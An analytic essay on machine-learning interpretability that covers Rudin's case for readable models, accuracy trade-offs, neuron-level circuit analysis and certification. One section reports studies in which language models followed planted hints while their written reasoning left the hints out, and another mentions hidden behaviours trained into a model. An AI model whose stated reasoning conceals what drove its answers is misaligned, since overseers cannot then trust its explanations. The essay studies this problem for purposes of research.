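The best-known case for inherently interpretable models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and people could use the explanation instead. If an explanation is right about 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which 10% it gets wrong.

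This objection is strong against explanations that imitate the model with a simpler one. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the COMPAS risk scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. The objection is weaker against a statement about what one correction would do, because such a statement can be true without describing the rest of the model.

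With a readable model, nobody has to imitate anything. An algorithm called CORELS produced this complete model for predicting arrests within two years, using data from Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
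- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for these data in under a minute.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Shorter forms also have fewer clerical errors. If clerks get each entry wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

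However, COMPAS isn't a very demanding benchmark. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand it too if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a short list can replace a secret commercial tool, but not that it can match the best complex model.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Breiman (2001), who named the Rashomon effect, thought that accuracy and simplicity were in conflict. He compared single decision trees with random forests. These are some of the error rates:

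| Dataset | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman's trees came from CART, a 1984 program that uses rules of thumb and doesn't optimise the tree as a whole, so better trees may have existed that CART couldn't find. Rudin also distinguishes noisy problems, in which people with identical records can have different outcomes, from problems with a definite answer, such as whether a picture contains a chair. Complex networks dominate the second kind, but Rudin holds that very simple models do about as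 well on most noisy problems with data in tables.

Breiman's figures partly support this. The forest has a large advantage on the letters data, where each case has a definite answer, and hardly any on the diabetes data. The glass data fit less clearly, because the forest is wrong 22% of the time but still beats the tree by eight percentage points.

Lending is a noisy problem, since two borrowers with the same record may not both repay. In 2018 FICO held a competition in which entrants were to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on these data, and an additive model from Rudin's own team won one of the prizes. (An *additive* model works out a separate effect for each feature, which can be a curve, and adds up the results.)

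Other comparisons suggest that readable models are sometimes slightly less accurate. The interpretable neural network for tables in *XNNTab* (2025) equalled XGBoost on two datasets and was slightly less accurate on three others. It also beat simpler readable models on nearly every dataset, so those models had failed to capture some useful patterns. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models are competitive on tables in general, particularly small ones, but lose accuracy where the outcome depends mainly on complicated interactions. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, which may be enough for a first look at the data but not for use in a hospital.

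The largest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested readable methods on 216 datasets, but it can't settle the question because it compared them only with one another. Some methods were consistently better than others at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, as a lender does, so a bank would have to try several. Methods that force a model to be short took much longer to train.

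Readable models can lose more accuracy on images, as seemed to happen with the regression that distinguished men's retinas from women's. Rudin points to networks that classify birds by comparing parts of a picture with typical parts, such as a blue jay's head, and that are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. These comparisons are part of the calculation, so they are a faithful but incomplete explanation of it. They don't show what makes two heads count as similar, and a person might see a likeness in colour where the network measured something else.

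### Many readable models

Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to explain why simple models so often do well. When data are noisy, complicated models tend to fit accidents of the training cases and then do worse on new ones. Developers respond by restricting themselves to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of these perform about equally well. If there are enough good models, some of them are probably very simple, because simple functions can approximate complicated ones. This gives developers a reason to look for a readable model but doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

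But if there are many good models, there may also be many good readable ones. Breiman imagines choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear equation. There are 142,506 ways to do this, and many of the resulting equations may come within 1% of the lowest error. The three he gives as an illustration use 14 different variables between them, and the only one that appears twice has a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. All three are readable, but they give quite different impressions of which variables matter. In his experiments with decision trees, removing a random 2 to 3% of the training data could produce a very different tree with almost the same error.

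A bank that had to use readable models could therefore still choose one whose reasons suited it. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making organisations report how accurate readable models are. Neither rule would determine which readable model to use. Examiners would still be much better off than with post-hoc explanations, because they could see everything the chosen model does. If the model used gender, the bank couldn't hide that by switching explanation methods.

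A single additive model can also have more than one readable form. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) warns that such models leave several things undetermined. Suppose the bank's model has an effect for each factor and a joint effect for history and utilisation. It could give the two factors no individual effects and a joint effect of 4 points when both are present, or it could give each an effect of 2 points and subtract 2 when only one is present. Every applicant gets the same score either way, but a chart of the effect of short history shows 0 in one version and 2 in the other. The bank can settle this with a convention, such as requiring joint effects to average zero, but the result then depends on which applicants it averages over.

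The loan formula is an inherently interpretable model, and both conflicting notices came from it. Publishing the formula would let applicants work out what any correction would do, but reducing it to two reasons would still require someone to choose how to treat the joint effect.

### Asking the language model

A language model can explain its own answers, either by writing out its reasoning beforehand or by giving an explanation afterwards. These explanations are easy to produce and use ordinary words, and people can ask follow-up questions. Reasoning written beforehand can also be part of how the model reaches the answer, because the model uses its earlier words as input when it produces later ones.

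Whether the text is faithful is a separate question, and researchers usually test it by tampering with the input. For a language model that assesses loan applications, the test could go like this:

1. Record the model's decision on an application.
2. Add something that shouldn't matter, such as a remark that a colleague would refuse this applicant.
3. If the decision changes to match the remark, check whether the written reasons mention it.

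The result is a rate of admission:

share admitted = decisions that followed the remark and mention it / all decisions that followed the remark

Language models often generate words partly at random, so some decisions would have changed even without the remark. A careful tester therefore reruns the model without the remark and subtracts the changes that occur.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an early test of this kind from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

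In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

If a planted remark changed a model's decision and its written reasoning leaves the remark out, the reasoning is incomplete. But reasoning that mentions the remark's influence may still omit something else, and the test can find only influences that somebody thought to plant. So harmless-looking reasoning is not enough to rule out a hidden influence.

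Different tests of self-explanations can also conflict, as they did in the study of in-context learning. And some figures that seem to measure faithfulness measure something else, such as whether the explanation is correct. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct judgements of whether news was reliable. They take this as a sign that the model reached right answers through wrong reasoning. That may be so, in which case the incorrect explanations were faithful. But the model may have reached its answers in some other way, which would make the explanations unfaithful as well, and the 25% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

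Self-explanations also disagree with attributions. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Shiyuan Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the sentiment of film reviews and score how much each word had mattered. They compared its scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which removes one word at a time. ChatGPT's explanations did about as well as the others on tests of faithfulness but differed considerably from them. A user who added self-explanation to LIME and occlusion would therefore have a third explanation to consider, and the test scores wouldn't help much in choosing among them.

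### Tracing the calculation

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of which parts of a neural network carry out which steps of a calculation. A network is made up of *neurons*, each of which computes one number from the numbers it receives. A *circuit* is a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers can test their explanation of a circuit by switching its neurons off or changing their values and checking whether the output changes as predicted, so they don't have to rely on what the network writes about itself.

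In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in language models based on what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. Most of the methods the researchers tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead, and the neurons helped show how. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

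*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations of the same network agree, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as by checking for "A or B" and ruling out "A and B", or by checking for "A without B" and "B without A".

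Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. They first searched for circuits that give the right output with the rest of the network removed:

circuit error = 1 − share of inputs on which the circuit and the whole network agree

They found 85 circuits with zero error. They then tried to label each neuron with a logical step, such as "A or B", that fitted its activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

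They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. To test a match, they replaced a neuron's value with its value for another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

The median number of circuit explanations grew with the size of the network, from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. No network had only one. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the calculation.

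Some of this variety is harmless. Short history, high utilisation and delinquency together are enough for a refusal, and so are short history, high utilisation and inquiries. Similarly, a network may contain several circuits that would each be enough. The labels are more troubling because they assign different logical steps to the *same* neurons. However, two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, which gives the tests few chances to rule out a wrong label. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, but they think somebody has to demonstrate that the problem disappears at scale.

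They also doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would help, since it would mean rejecting a quite different explanation for having one extra neuron. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. A developer trying to remove a fault would be satisfied if switching off the chosen neurons removed it. Having several competing explanations is more of a problem for an auditor who wants to know whether the network relies on income or on a stand-in for race.

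### Which parts to read

Researchers also disagree about what the parts of an explanation should be. Anthropic (2023) set out what became the standard view, that single neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons respond to unrelated things. The usual example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the mixed activity into a larger number of learned features. But the second network only approximates the first, so it can introduce its own errors.

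Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the early evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the older image network were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in better-designed networks of the same size trained on the same data. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of the neurons in a language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis.

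In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported evidence on the same side in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated jobs if judged by what activates it, but what it adds is the same in both cases, making the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented related concepts.

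Part of the dispute therefore arises because the explanations answer different questions, as the two loan notices do. An account of what activates a neuron can differ from an account of what the neuron contributes, and both can be correct.

An explanation may also be far too long for a person to read, even if each neuron in it is understandable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that one language model did almost as well with only its most active neurons, about 8% of those in the parts of the network they tested. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models and found that within each family of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it still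 needed about 20 times as many as the smallest for each word or part of a word.

Compactness doesn't settle the choice between neurons and learned features either. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from a sparse autoencoder's features. Even if neurons were easy to interpret, the problem that Méloux and colleagues found would remain, since the same few neurons in their networks had many consistent interpretations.

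### Checking the output instead

Afroogh and colleagues want to replace the aim of explaining black boxes to users. They have nearly 50 authors, including Stefan Haufe and Amir-Hossein Karimi, whose own proposals would give explanations a formal or causal standard. Their replacement has four parts:

- *Interactive AI*: experts in medicine, say, help develop a system and then test and certify its outputs. Other people rely on the certified system as patients rely on a prescription.
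- *AI epistemology*: researchers work out when an AI's output counts as scientific knowledge.
- *User-sensible AI*: professionals pass on verified results in a form that suits a particular group, such as children or patients.
- *Model-centred interpretability*: developers keep using LIME, SHAP and circuit analysis to find faults, without presenting the results as justifications for decisions.

Their main analogy is paracetamol (acetaminophen). Clinical trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how, and people have used it safely for decades. They think verification suits AI agents even better, because several agents may call tools in an unpredictable order. A secure log of what the agents did would be more reliable than an explanation written afterwards.

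They also argue that explaining a black box is self-defeating. If the explanation fully matches the model, the model wasn't a black box and needed no explanation. If it doesn't, a further explanation has to account for how the two are related, and so on endlessly.

This second argument is unconvincing. A partial explanation can be true without a second explanation of what it omits. The argument also assumes much of its conclusion, because explainable AI, by the paper's definition, produces explanations that are unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The Shapley values for the loan are exact, and so is the statement that correcting utilisation would reverse the refusal, because both come from running the bank's own model.

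Experts could check the explanations, but Afroogh and colleagues argue that approving an unfaithful explanation only produces "expert-endorsed misinformation". This objection holds if the experts judge an explanation by how plausible it sounds, but not if they run the model to see whether a stated correction has the stated effect.

Moving to verification would not end disagreement. Afroogh and colleagues concede that experts bring the biases of their disciplines, that powerful interests could take control of certification, and that reviews could delay deployment. Developers who used LIME and SHAP under another name would still get conflicting results.

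Certification makes most sense where someone can check the outcome, as with a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm. A bank rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it can't check most of its refusals. US lenders must still give their principal reasons for a refusal. And a certificate that the model is right 95% of the time wouldn't help an applicant whose record shows high credit utilisation because of a clerical error. A human expert could review that refusal, but would first have to know which entries in the record the decision depended on.
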